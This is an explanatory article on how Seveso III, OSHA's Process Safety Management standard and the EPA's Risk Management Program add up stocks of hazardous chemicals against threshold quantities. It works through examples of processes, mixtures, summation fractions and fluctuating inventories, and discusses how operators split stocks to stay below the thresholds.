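# How chemical threshold rules add up stocks, and how operators divide stocks to stay below them

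## What is a threshold quantity, and what does a rule for adding up have to settle?

A threshold quantity is the amount of a dangerous substance at which the duties of a chemical accident law begin. The harm that a leak, fire or explosion can do grows with the amount that escapes, and legislators have not wanted to ask a workshop with one cylinder of chlorine for the safety paperwork of a refinery. They therefore publish a list of substances with a figure in pounds or tonnes beside each, low for the most dangerous and higher for the rest. (Some laws on artificial intelligence now work in a similar way, with duties that start at a set amount of computation used to train a model.)

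Each law also needs an aggregation rule that specifies which amounts an operator must add together before comparing the total with the threshold. The threshold alone does not determine whether a site falls under the law, because the site may hold the same substance in a dozen tanks, or in drums that come and go every week.

A good deal of money and effort can depend on that sum, because the duties all begin at once. *General Applicability*, the United States Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) guidance for site owners, allows no grace period. An owner must have the whole safety programme in place by the day the stock first passes the threshold. Below the threshold, the detailed programme does not apply, but the EPA notes in an answer to operators that the Clean Air Act still imposes a general duty to operate safely, whatever the quantity.

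### Three regimes

The European law is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), commonly called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It aims to prevent major accidents and limit the harm they do to staff, neighbours and the environment. Operators count stocks across the establishment, which is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. Each substance has two thresholds, called qualifying quantities, which sort establishments into a lower and an upper tier. A lower-tier operator must tell the authorities what it holds and how much, and must write and carry out a major-accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also write an internal emergency plan and a safety report, which describes the accidents that could happen and shows that the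 operator has taken the necessary measures against them. According to the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), the directive applies to over 11,000 industrial installations, and major accidents averaged fewer than 22 a year from 2019 to 2022.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard (PSM) in February 1992. OSHA had started work on it after several major disasters at home and abroad, and in November 1990 Congress required such a standard in its amendments to the Clean Air Act. The standard protects employees, and its text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a catastrophic release by the serious danger it presents to people in the workplace. Thresholds for the listed toxic and reactive chemicals run from 100 lb for phosgene, through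 1,500 lb for chlorine and 10,000 lb for anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, up to 15,000 lb for a few others. An employer at or above the threshold must have a team analyse the hazards and revisit the analysis every five years. It must also write operating procedures, train operators, inspect equipment, investigate incidents and audit its own compliance. Employers add up the quantity in each process, which means any activity involving a listed chemical. Vessels count as a single process if pipes or hoses join them, or if they stand close enough to take part in the same release.

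The same amendments of 1990 required the EPA to address the danger to people outside the fence. The agency responded with the Risk Management Program rule (RMP rule), published as *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996). It applies to any site with more than a threshold quantity of a regulated substance in a process, and the EPA copied the material parts of OSHA's definition of a process word for word. The site itself is called the stationary source, and an owner looks for processes within its limits. Owners must assess how far a worst-case release would reach, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and file a plan that the public can see. These duties come in three levels. The lightest apply to processes whose worst case would reach no member of the public and which have had no accident with off-site consequences in the past five years. The heaviest mostly apply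 to processes that are already under PSM or belong to one of nine listed industries, such as oil refining and pulp milling.

The requirements of the American programme have changed with each recent administration. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw or cut back many of those it had added in 2024, but according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the proposal does not address the definition of a stationary source. An owner's duties above the threshold are separate from how the owner works out whether the site is above it.

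### Two tanks of ammonia

Suppose a cold-storage company keeps anhydrous ammonia, a common refrigerant, in two tanks of 9,000 lb each. OSHA's threshold is 10,000 lb. Each tank is below the threshold, but together they hold 18,000 lb, which is well above it.

Suppose a company has two tanks, each holding 9,000 lb of ammonia. If a pipe joins the tanks, they form one process and the company must count 18,000 lb. It must also count 18,000 lb if the tanks are unconnected but stand side by side, and one fire could break open both. If they stand at opposite ends of a large yard, too far apart for one accident to involve both, the company has two processes of 9,000 lb each and no PSM duties.

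A European operator would add together the ammonia in the two tanks wherever they stood on the site. The operator would still have no duties under Seveso III, because 18,000 lb is about 8 tonnes and the lower tier for ammonia starts at 50 tonnes.

### The four choices

An aggregation rule has to settle which substances the operator adds together, over what area, at what time, and under whose control. In outline, the three regimes settle these points as follows.

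| | Seveso III | OSHA's PSM standard | EPA's RMP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substances** | Different substances with the same kind of hazard, each as a fraction of its own threshold | Flammable liquids with each other, flammable gases with each other; each toxic substance alone | Each substance alone, with a special rule for flammable mixtures |
| **Space** | The whole establishment | One process | One process |
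| **Moment** | The largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time | The amount that could escape at one point in time | The largest amount present at any one time |
| **Control** | One operator | One employer, or a group of affiliated employers | One person or company, or several under common control |

Inventory splitting means dividing a stock among vessels, places, times or owners so that no counted unit reaches the threshold. Each entry in the table allows a different way of doing this.

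A rule for adding up has to settle whether different substances count together. If a law counts each substance separately, an operator can replace half of a large stock of one flammable liquid with a different one and have two small totals instead of one large one, even though a fire in the store would burn both. A law that adds different substances together prevents this, but it needs a way to compare a tonne of one with a tonne of another, and the Seveso summation rule uses fractions to do so.

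A rule also has to settle the space over which stocks are added up, which could be anything from a single vessel to a whole company. If each vessel were counted separately, an operator could stay below any threshold by buying smaller tanks. A company-wide total would include tanks hundreds of miles apart that no single accident could involve. PSM, the RMP rule and Seveso III all fall between these extremes, and under each of them a second tank stops counting toward the total once it is far enough away. Under PSM and the RMP rule it may be far enough away while still on the same site, as with the two tanks in the yard, but under Seveso III the operator has to move it to another site.

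The choice of when to measure a stock matters most to a business that regularly uses up and replaces a chemical. A plant may use 100,000 lb of ammonia a year from one tank that never holds more than 9,000 lb and is refilled about once a month. Only 9,000 lb counts toward the threshold. The EPA ignores the yearly flow because it is concerned with the most that could escape in a single event. An operator can therefore stay below the threshold by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries.

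A rule also has to settle who controls the stock, because someone must be responsible for the duties it imposes. The RMP rule uses corporate control, so two divisions of one company on the same site count their stocks together even if each has its own manager, while unrelated companies there count only what they run themselves. OSHA interprets its own standard as having a similar limit. If the cold-storage company handed its second tank to an unrelated firm to own and operate, each firm would have 9,000 lb to count, even if neither tank moved.

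Splitting a stock is sometimes legitimate. In non-binding guidance attached to the PSM standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, OSHA suggests that small businesses reduce their stocks below the threshold by ordering smaller shipments. Where that is not feasible, it suggests spreading the stock over places "where a release in one location will not cause a release in another location". Moving tanks far enough apart that they cannot fail together makes the worst accident smaller, but transferring them to another company without moving them does not.

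### Counting the site or counting the process

Of the four choices, the regimes differ most on space. Under Seveso III an operator adds up the stock on a whole site, while under the OSHA and EPA rules it adds up one process at a time. Thirteen of the 9,000 lb tanks on one very large site would hold 117,000 lb, or about 53 tonnes. If no pipes connect the tanks and they stand too far apart for a fire or explosion to spread from one to the next, the employer has thirteen processes under PSM, all below the threshold, and has no PSM duties. Under Seveso III the operator adds all thirteen, passes 50 tonnes and runs a lower-tier establishment.

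The European law adds up stocks over a wider unit than the American one, but its thresholds are much higher, so it is not simply the stricter of the two. Its lower-tier thresholds are about 11 times OSHA's for ammonia, nearly 15 times for chlorine and between six and seven times for phosgene. A single tank with 20 tonnes of ammonia holds more than four times OSHA's threshold but less than half of the Seveso one. The American standard is therefore more likely to cover a big tank on its own, while the European directive is more likely to cover a big stock in many scattered tanks.

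OSHA had to defend counting by process early on. Its proposal of July 1990 used the plural "processes", and several companies asked whether they had to add up everything on the premises. As OSHA (2007) recounts in an official interpretation of the standard, it replied that November that what matters is how much could escape at one point in time. If a plant holds more than the threshold in total but uses it in small amounts in different places, OSHA reasoned, a catastrophic release of the entire stock is unlikely. Companies and trade associations, including Shell, BP and Union Carbide, accepted this almost without exception. They had an interest in doing so, because counting by process brings fewer of their tanks under the standard. The physical argument is still sound, provided that the tanks really are separate.

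That proviso is the weak point of counting by process, because the operator is the first to predict how far an accident would spread and gains by predicting that it would not spread far. The EPA's *What is the definition of "process"?* leaves the owner to make a "reasonable determination" of whether two vessels could be involved in the same accident, and advises the owner to document it. An inspector or a court may later disagree, but by then the plant may have run for years without a hazard analysis.

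A Seveso operator has little need to make such a prediction when it totals its main stocks, and it cannot lower the total by moving tanks around the site. But the total may include tanks that could never fail together, like the thirteen above, and the higher thresholds leave out some dangerous sites. *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025), a paper in the journal *Chemical Engineering Transactions*, covers establishments that fall below both tiers yet pose a risk of events equivalent to a major industrial accident.

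## How are different substances, mixtures and changing stocks counted?

A chemical site rarely holds only one dangerous substance, and the amounts change with every delivery. Seveso III goes further than the other two regimes in adding different substances together.

### The Seveso formula

Annex I of the European Union's directive contains two lists of thresholds. One has 48 entries for named substances or groups of substances, such as chlorine and ammonia. The other sets a threshold for each category of hazard, such as H2, which covers many substances that are toxic to breathe. When a named substance also fits a category, the operator normally uses the threshold listed for that substance.

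The operator first compares each substance with its own upper-tier threshold. One stock that reaches it makes the whole site upper tier, and there is no need to add anything up. If no stock does, the operator turns to the summation rule. It divides the quantity q of each substance by that substance's upper-tier qualifying quantity, QU, and adds the results. The site is upper tier if

q₁/QU₁ + q₂/QU₂ + q₃/QU₃ + … ≥ 1

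If the total is below 1, the operator goes through the same steps with the lower-tier qualifying quantities, QL. The site is lower tier if a single stock reaches its lower-tier threshold, or if

q₁/QL₁ + q₂/QL₂ + q₃/QL₃ + … ≥ 1

A site that falls short on both counts is outside the directive.

The operator calculates each of these sums three times, once for each kind of harm. The health sum covers toxic substances (categories H1 to H3), the physical sum covers substances that burn, explode or feed a fire (P1 to P8), and the environmental sum covers substances that harm aquatic life (E1 and E2). A named substance counts towards every sum that matches its hazards. A site meets the threshold if any one of the three sums reaches 1.

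*COMAH 2015* (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, 2015) explains how this works under the British regulations that implement the directive. It describes the sums as a way to find the overall hazard of everything on the site. A substance with several kinds of hazard appears in more than one sum, and within a sum the operator uses the lowest threshold that applies to it. In the paper's example, a substance counts both as an ordinary flammable liquid, with a lower-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes, and as a self-reactive one, with a threshold of 50 tonnes, so the operator divides its quantity by 50.

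The operator never adds the three totals together, so a site can reach 0.9 in each and have no duties, even if a fire among its fuels could break open its tanks of toxic gas.

Annex I has a fourth group of categories, "other hazards", for substances that react dangerously with water. Those in O1 react violently, those in O2 give off flammable gas and those in O3 give off toxic gas. None of the three sums includes this group, so each category counts only against its own threshold. A site could hold 90 tonnes in O1, 90 tonnes in O2 and 45 tonnes in O3, each nine-tenths of its lower-tier threshold, and stay outside the directive as long as the substances had no other listed hazard. If a fourth sum covered the group, these stocks would total 2.7. The annex gives no reason for the omission, and it is hard to see a physical one, since a single flood could reach all three stocks.

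### Chlorine and other toxic substances

The examples below use these thresholds from Annex I, in tonnes.

| Substance or category | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Listed carcinogens, taken together | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ethylene oxide | 5 | 50 |
| Propylene oxide | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| H1, the most acutely toxic substances | 5 | 20 |
| H2, other acutely toxic substances | 50 | 200 |
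| P5a, the most volatile flammable liquids and those above their boiling point | 10 | 50 |
| P5b, flammable liquids at dangerous pressure or temperature | 50 | 200 |
| P5c, other flammable liquids | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| E1, substances most hazardous to aquatic life | 100 | 200 |

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of H2 substances with no entry of their own. Neither stock reaches its lower-tier threshold. The lower-tier health sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, and the upper-tier sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site is lower tier. Each tonne of chlorine adds 0.1 to the lower-tier sum and each tonne of the other substances adds 0.02, so cutting the chlorine to just under 5 tonnes would take the site out of the directive.

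Chlorine is an H2 substance, but it keeps its own threshold of 10 tonnes inside the sum, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). Only unnamed substances take the threshold of their category. If the operator could count chlorine under H2 instead, the sum would be 31/50, or 0.62, and the site would have no duties. The group discusses the directive with the European Commission. Its answers are meant to help member states apply the law consistently, but they are not an official position of the Commission, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

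The same answer has an odd effect on the environmental sum, which includes chlorine because it is very toxic to aquatic life. Other substances in that hazard category (E1) have a threshold of 100 tonnes, but chlorine's is still 10 tonnes. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 45 tonnes of other E1 substances has a total of 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and becomes lower tier. If the 100-tonne threshold applied to chlorine too, the total would be 0.51.

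Companies also asked the Seveso Expert Group whether two named substances must be added together. In their example, a company holds 4 tonnes of ethylene oxide and 4 tonnes of propylene oxide, each just below its lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. The group says they must be added, because a substance with its own entry still belongs to a hazard category. The lower-tier sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, which is above 1, and the upper-tier sum is 0.16, which is below 1, so the site is lower tier.

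Some entries in Annex I cover several substances, and within such an entry the operator adds tonnes rather than fractions. One entry lists carcinogens, including hydrazine and 1,2-dibromoethane, with thresholds of 0.5 and 2 tonnes for their combined quantity. According to the group's answer, a site that holds more than 2 tonnes of them in total is upper tier, even if it has less than 2 tonnes of each. For example, a site with 1.2 tonnes of hydrazine and 1 tonne of 1,2-dibromoethane would be upper tier because it holds 2.2 tonnes in total.

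### What the fractions assume

A tonne of phosgene is far more dangerous than a tonne of solvent, so the total tonnage of different substances is a poor measure of a site's danger. Dividing each stock by its own threshold, the amount legislators thought large enough to regulate, expresses every stock as a share of its threshold. These shares can then be added, so a stock at 0.6 of its threshold and another at 0.5 give a total of 1.1.

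Adding stocks this way means treating a full threshold of any substance in a sum as equally serious. It also means treating fractions of a threshold as serious in proportion to their size, so that half the threshold of one substance plus half the threshold of another is as serious as a full threshold of either. The ratio between two substances' thresholds therefore determines how much a tonne of one counts relative to a tonne of the other. One tonne of phosgene counts as much as 33 tonnes of chlorine, at either tier.

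The thresholds reflect more than how dangerous a substance is, because several of these exchange rates differ between the two tiers. A tonne of chlorine counts the same as 5 tonnes of unnamed H2 substances in the lower-tier sum and 8 tonnes in the upper-tier sum. A tonne of ethylene oxide counts for twice as much as a tonne of chlorine in the lower-tier sum, but half as much in the upper-tier sum.

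Some thresholds also reflect policy. Petrol and other petroleum products have their own entry, with a lower-tier threshold of 2,500 tonnes. The expert group says the threshold is this high because the industry has largely standardised its technology and safety systems for petrol, and because legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out of the directive. The fraction an operator gets by dividing its petrol stock by 2,500 tonnes therefore depends partly on these considerations.

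The European Union does weight one group of substances by measured toxicity. The entry for dioxins and related furans has a threshold of 1 kilogram, and the operator multiplies the weight of each compound by a factor from a World Health Organization evaluation before adding it to the total. The most toxic dioxin, TCDD, has a factor of 1, and the least toxic compound on the list has a factor of 0.0003, so it takes more than 3 tonnes of that compound to count as much as 1 kilogram of TCDD. This works because dioxins do similar harm and differ mainly in strength. No such common scale exists for comparing a substance that burns the lungs with one that damages the nerves.

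The rough exchange rates between substances are good enough to stop an operator from escaping the directive by swapping part of a stock for a different substance, but they are less suited to ranking sites by danger. A site with a total of 1.2 is not necessarily more likely to hurt someone than a site with a total of 0.9, and it would not necessarily hurt more people if it failed.

### One solvent counted as three

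The danger of a flammable liquid depends on what it is and how a company keeps it. If a tank of cool solvent leaks, the solvent forms a pool that gives off vapour slowly. If the solvent is under pressure at a temperature above its boiling point, part of it turns to vapour as soon as the vessel opens, and the vapour can drift and explode. The directive therefore has three categories for flammable liquids, with lower-tier thresholds from 10 to 5,000 tonnes.

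The Seveso Expert Group considered a site that stores 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, keeps 10 tonnes at raised pressure and temperature, and uses 5 tonnes above the boiling point. According to the group, the operator treats these stocks as if they were three different substances and enters each in the sum with its own threshold, rather than applying the strictest threshold to the whole amount.

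| Stock of o-xylene | Category | Lower-tier fraction | Upper-tier fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 t, ordinary conditions | P5c | 5,000/5,000 = 1 | 5,000/50,000 = 0.1 |
| 10 t, raised pressure and temperature | P5b | 10/50 = 0.2 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| 5 t, above boiling point | P5a | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/50 = 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **1.7** | **0.25** |

The site is lower tier because the 5,000 tonnes in ordinary storage reach the threshold alone. If the site had only 2,000 tonnes in ordinary storage, no stock would reach its threshold, but the fractions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 would add up to 1.1, and that sum would still make the site lower tier.

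If the operator had to apply the strictest threshold to everything, its 5,015 tonnes would be about 100 times the upper-tier limit of 50 tonnes. A few tonnes of hot solvent would then decide the status of a whole tank farm. The group's answer avoids this, but the operator has to sort its stock by temperature and pressure. Where conditions fluctuate, the group advises assuming the worst case.

OSHA draws a similar distinction, but excludes flammable liquid entirely if it is stored in an atmospheric tank (one kept at about normal air pressure) and stays below its boiling point without chilling. The exemption covers only storage, so liquid in tanks used for mixing, heating or blending counts.

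### Small quantities and the 2% rule

Most sites have some small stocks, such as a few gas cylinders in a workshop or a drum of disinfectant beside the water supply. Annex I allows an operator to leave a substance out of the total if the quantity is no more than 2% of its threshold and the substance is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, the 2% limit is 200 kilograms when the operator checks for lower-tier status and 500 kilograms for upper-tier status. A small bottle of propane beside a large chlorine tank would have to be counted, because a fire at the bottle could damage the tank.

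According to the Seveso Expert Group, an operator may apply the rule to one location even if it has much more of the same substance elsewhere. The site with 6 tonnes of chlorine could leave out another 150 kilograms in a remote pump house. A substance may also count in one sum but not in another. Three tonnes of a substance would be 6% of a 50-tonne health threshold but 1.5% of a 200-tonne environmental threshold. If the substance was safely placed, the operator would count it only in the health sum.

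One omission can change a total by no more than 0.02, so the rule mostly saves paperwork. Many omissions could matter more, because the group's answer sets no limit on the number of separate locations. Fifty isolated stores of 200 kilograms would hold 10 tonnes of chlorine, enough for lower-tier status if the operator had to count them. This would be inconvenient for most companies, and each store would have to be unable to start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The divided stock would also be much less likely to escape all at once.

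The 2% rule affects only whether a site falls under the directive. An operator of a covered site that has to write a safety report must still mention the small stocks in it and explain why they pose no major hazard. The group accepts that a detailed risk analysis may not be necessary.

### Different substances under the American rules

Under OSHA's current instructions to its inspectors, which took effect in January 2024, employers add up all the flammable liquids in a process and, separately, all the flammable gases. They count each listed toxic chemical on its own. AKOSH's *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (2024), issued by Alaska's workplace safety agency, reproduces these instructions.

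An employer can add up flammable liquids or gases without using fractions, because they all have the same threshold of 10,000 lb. OSHA can avoid weighting one substance against another only because it never adds substances with different thresholds. This leaves some dangerous combinations uncounted. A process with 9,000 lb of flammable liquid and 9,000 lb of flammable gas is below the threshold for each, although one fire could consume all 18,000 lb.

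The gap is wider for toxic chemicals. Suppose a process contains 1,400 lb of chlorine, against OSHA's threshold of 1,500 lb, and 90 lb of phosgene, against a threshold of 100 lb. Neither chemical brings the process under the standard. A Seveso-style sum using OSHA's thresholds would be 0.93 + 0.9, or 1.83. The Seveso directive would not apply to these stocks either, because the sum using its own lower-tier thresholds is only about 0.2.

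Under the EPA's rule, owners count each substance separately, even if it is flammable. The agency's guidance shows how this differs from OSHA's standard, using the example of three reactor vessels that each contain 5,000 lb of a different flammable liquid and are connected, or close enough together to count as one process. Under OSHA's standard, the employer has 15,000 lb of flammable liquid and is above the threshold. Under the EPA's rule, the owner has three separate stocks of 5,000 lb, each below its own threshold.

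The three vessels together hold about 6.8 tonnes. Under Seveso III, the fraction of the threshold this represents depends on the liquid's category. Liquids volatile enough for the EPA's list would mostly fall into P5a, which has a 10-tonne threshold, giving 0.68. Less volatile liquids would give 6.8/50, or about 0.14, at dangerous pressure or temperature, and little more than 0.001 in ordinary storage.

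| Regime | How the three vessels count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's PSM standard | 15,000 lb together, against a threshold of 10,000 lb | The standard applies |
| EPA's RMP rule | Three stocks of 5,000 lb, each below its own threshold | The rule does not apply |
| Seveso III | 6.8 tonnes together, giving a lower-tier sum of 0.68 or less | The directive does not apply unless other stocks on the site bring the sum to 1 |

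Seveso III and PSM both require the company to add the three liquids together, but the 15,000 lb total reaches only the PSM threshold. Under Seveso III, the operator must also count stock elsewhere on the site. Another 3.2 tonnes of category P5a liquid there would bring the sum above 1, and the directive would apply.

OSHA's total better indicates the size of a fire that reached all three vessels. The EPA's approach is simpler for the owner, who needs only one total for each chemical, but an owner could stay below the thresholds by splitting a stock among several similar solvents.

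### Mixtures

Companies dilute many dangerous chemicals in water or a solvent, or sell them in blends. The rules therefore have to specify the concentration below which a mixture doesn't count, and whether the operator counts the whole mixture or only the dangerous part.

Under the European directive, an operator treats a mixture like the pure substance as long as its concentration stays within limits set by EU law on classifying chemicals. Methanol is both toxic and flammable, and has a different limit for each property. According to the Seveso Expert Group, a solution no longer counts as methanol once it has lost any of the pure substance's hazard classifications. The operator then has to classify it by the hazards that remain.

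A mixture that counts at all counts at its full weight. The group notes that operators may use the net content only for explosive and pyrotechnic articles, such as fireworks. A hundred tonnes of a toxic solution therefore counts as 100 tonnes, including the water. If the operator dilutes the solution until it loses its classification, none of it counts, although it still contains the same amount of the toxic chemical.

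When a mixture contains a named substance, the directive does not make clear whether the operator should use the threshold for that substance or the one for the mixture's hazard category. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues recommend the category in most cases, because the mixture as a whole is not the named substance. They make an exception for standard industrial grades that are close to 100% pure. Without this exception, a company could claim a higher threshold by pointing to a trace of impurity. Where Annex I states a concentration for a named substance, that concentration determines which threshold applies. For example, the formaldehyde entry applies only at concentrations of 90% or more.

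Sometimes nobody knows how toxic part of a mixture is. The same authors estimated that as little as about 1% of an ingredient could bring a mixture into the directive if the danger came from skin contact, and 0.04% if it came from breathing the vapour. They still suggest that operators tolerate data gaps of up to 1%, because a lower limit would be impractical. A later paper, *COMAH 2015 practical classification of mixtures on COMAH establishments*, notes that when a site makes or dilutes mixtures, the hazard classification on the supplier's data sheet may no longer apply. Working out a new one often takes expert judgement.

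OSHA took more than twenty years to settle on a clear rule for mixtures. Its standard lists 137 chemicals but gives a minimum concentration for only 11. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals and Covered Concentrations* (2016), an OSHA memorandum to its regional offices, describes how the agency's position on the other 126 changed. In December 1992 OSHA told employers that the thresholds applied only to pure chemicals. In June 1993 it said they applied at commercial grades, which it said were mostly around 99% pure. From 1994 it defined commercial grade as the highest concentration that suppliers typically sold and shipped, so employers had to search chemical catalogues to find out whether the law applied to their plants.

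This confusion led a federal court to dismiss a criminal indictment in 2001. The case followed a 1999 explosion at Concept Sciences, a company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that was processing a solution of 86.5% hydroxylamine. The highest commercial grade at the time was 50%. The hydroxylamine exceeded the threshold only if the water in the solution counted too. The court found that OSHA's letters did not make clear which concentrations were covered or whether to include the weight of the solvent, so the company's president had no fair notice that the standard applied.

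OSHA replaced the old policy in June 2015 and revised the new one in July 2016. It adopted a test that the EPA had used since 1994. If a chemical has no listed concentration, an employer now counts it when it makes up at least 1% of a mixture by weight, and counts only the chemical's own weight. In OSHA's example, a process contains 2,000 lb of a mixture that is half chloropicrin, a toxic liquid with a threshold of 500 lb. The process falls under the standard because it contains 1,000 lb of chloropicrin.

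OSHA and the EPA now count most toxic chemicals the same way, and the 2024 instructions keep the 1% test. The EPA's guidance for owners has been out of date since the policy changed, because it still describes OSHA as differing from the EPA by counting the entire weight of a toxic mixture.

Under the 1% test, an employer can also leave out a chemical that hardly evaporates. Its partial pressure, which measures how much of it is in the vapour above the liquid, must be below 10 millimetres of mercury, a little over 1% of normal air pressure. In one of OSHA's examples, a process holds 11,000 lb of a 3% solution, which contains 330 lb of a chemical with a threshold of 100 lb. The employer need not count the chemical because its partial pressure is only 7 millimetres. The employer must document the partial pressure.

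Employers do not count very weak mixtures, however large the stock. For example, 20,000 lb of a gas mixture with 0.9% diborane contains 180 lb of diborane, which is above the 100 lb threshold, but the employer counts none of it. But if other parts of the same process hold 100 lb of diborane in stronger mixtures, the standard covers the whole process, including the part with the weak mixture.

A few chemicals have special rules. OSHA lists ammonia, hydrogen chloride and several others in anhydrous form only, so ordinary hydrochloric acid does not count. Ammonia in water counts under a separate entry if it makes up more than 44% of the solution. The EPA starts counting ammonia solutions at 20%, with a threshold of 20,000 lb of ammonia, which means that an owner needs 80,000 lb of a 25% solution to reach it. With formaldehyde solutions of 37% or more, OSHA counts the entire weight. For 1,500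 lb of a 50% solution this decides the matter, because the solution exceeds the threshold of 1,000 lb and the 750 lb of formaldehyde in it does not.

Flammable mixtures count in full under both American rules. The instructions that AKOSH adopted give the example of a slurry containing 8,000 lb of flammable liquid and 2,000 lb of a solid that does not burn. Because the slurry as a whole ignites below 100°F, the employer counts all 10,000 lb, which is the threshold. The EPA requires owners to count the whole mixture if it contains more than 1% of a listed flammable substance and meets a strict test for volatility and ease of burning.

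This last rule changes the result for the three reactor vessels. While the three liquids are in separate vessels, the owner compares the 5,000 lb of each with that liquid's own threshold. If the owner blended them and the blend met the test, all 15,000 lb would count as a single flammable mixture, above the 10,000 lb threshold. The EPA's rule would then apply, even though the weight and the danger of fire would be much the same.

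### Stocks that rise and fall

All three regimes go by the largest stock rather than the yearly flow, but they differ on how an operator calculates that stock.

The EPA counts the largest amount a vessel actually holds at any one time. A tank that could hold 60,000 lb but never contains more than 45,000 lb counts as 45,000 lb. But owners who keep a tank empty for emergencies must count the amount they might put in it in an emergency.

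In Europe, an operator must also count what is likely to be present. The Seveso Expert Group accepts that national practice varies, and that authorities may use the quantity an operator expects to hold, the capacity of its tanks or the quantity in its permit. The choice can decide whether the directive applies. For example, an operator with a 60-tonne ammonia tank that it never fills beyond 45 tonnes exceeds the lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes if the authority counts capacity, but not if it counts expected stock.

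British operators must also count substances that their site could foreseeably generate if they lost control of a process, according to *FAQs by Regulation*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). For example, if two stored chemicals might produce a noxious gas when mixed, the operator has to consider how close together it keeps them. HSE accepts that this takes judgement and that operators of similar sites may legitimately reach different conclusions.

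None of the regimes makes an exception for a short peak. The Seveso Expert Group has said that the directive has no provision to exclude sites that exceed a threshold for less than six months. It added that an operator whose stock temporarily falls below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, since it would otherwise have to resubmit its notification and safety report when the stock rose above it again.

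Goods that are only passing through a warehouse still count towards its total. The group considered a warehouse that always held 20 tonnes of the most acutely toxic substances. The operator claimed 16 tonnes as storage in transit, which would leave 4 tonnes, below the lower-tier threshold of 5. The directive exempts temporary storage during transport, but only outside establishments. Under the group's answer, all 20 tonnes count and the warehouse is upper tier. An accident on any day could involve all 20 tonnes, even if the individual drums change every week.

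OSHA's instructions describe a similar case, in which a warehouse stores shaving cream and hair spray in cans that use flammable gas as a propellant. Its stock of gas is sometimes above the 10,000 lb threshold and sometimes below. Each can holds very little, but one fire could spread through them all, so the employer must count the gas in all the cans together. At a tenth of a pound each, 100,000 cans would reach the threshold. The standard doesn't apply while the stock is below the threshold, but every part of the safety programme must be in place whenever the stock reaches it.

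In practice this pushes companies with fluctuating stocks towards permanent compliance, because they can't write a hazard analysis and train a workforce in the week before a large delivery. The EPA advises owners who expect to exceed a threshold occasionally to file their plan in advance. An employer that wants to stay outside PSM has to keep its stock below the threshold at all times, and AKOSH's text of the OSHA instructions requires it to be ready to prove this. Limiting each delivery and recording the stock daily would help. An annual average would not be enough, since a process that averages 6,000 lb over the year may hold 12,000 lb on some days.

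## When do separate vessels count as one process in American law?

An American employer compares its stock with the threshold one process at a time, so it has to know which vessels count as one process. OSHA and the EPA define a process in almost identical terms, as any activity that involves a listed chemical, such as storing it, using it or moving it around the site. The definition, as OSHA quoted it in its 2007 interpretation, also treats "any group of vessels which are interconnected" as a single process. It treats separate vessels the same way if they stand where a listed chemical "could be involved in a potential release". The EPA counts drums, cylinders, pipes and hoses as vessels, as well as tanks and reactors.

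Vessels can count as one process because they are either interconnected or co-located. According to OSHA, to add up the contents of unconnected vessels, an inspector must show that a release from one could contribute to a release from another. For connected vessels, the inspector only has to show the connection, because OSHA presumes that everything in a connected process can be involved in the same catastrophe.

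OSHA defended this reading in 2007 by citing the word "or" between the two kinds of vessel, but its standard uses "and", as the agency had quoted correctly earlier in the same notice. The "or" is in the EPA's version. The error does not prove OSHA wrong, since "and" can simply join two items in a list, but the wording supports OSHA's reading less strongly than the agency claimed. Oil refiners have contested the reading in the Motiva and Wynnewood cases.

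### How the definition arose

OSHA's first draft, proposed in July 1990, defined a process as any activity by an employer that involved a highly hazardous chemical. The definition did not mention connections or distance, and it set no limit on how far the activity might extend. OSHA received over 175 written comments, including the companies' questions about the plural "processes". The American Paper Institute complained that an employer with chemicals in different parts of one facility could not tell when the rule would apply.

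OSHA answered in November 1990 that it had not meant employers to add up amounts across a whole facility, because small amounts in different places were unlikely to escape all at once. In the final rule of February 1992, it agreed with commenters that small amounts spread over several processes posed less risk of catastrophe than a full threshold quantity in one. However, OSHA did not claim that an amount just below the threshold was safe.

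The final rule changed "processes" to "a process" and added the words about connected and nearby vessels. OSHA drew on API 750, a guide to managing process hazards published by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil refiners' leading trade association. API 750 covered buildings, containers and equipment that "could reasonably be expected to participate in a catastrophic release" because they were physically connected or close together. OSHA reads its own rule to count connected vessels as one process because of the connection alone, whether or not they could be expected to take part in the same release.

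OSHA chose a threshold of 10,000 lb of flammable material in the process because it found the test in API 750 too complex. API 750 applied where a plant could suddenly release more than five tons of gas or vapour within minutes, which a company had to work out from credible failures and the properties of its materials. Five US tons is 10,000 lb, so the figure stayed the same, but employers now compare it with the amount in their vessels instead of the predicted release.

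### Pipes, hoses and valves

If pipes or hoses carry a regulated substance between two vessels, the owner should, under EPA guidance, add up the contents of both vessels and of whatever connects them. The owner should generally count a pipeline at its full capacity.

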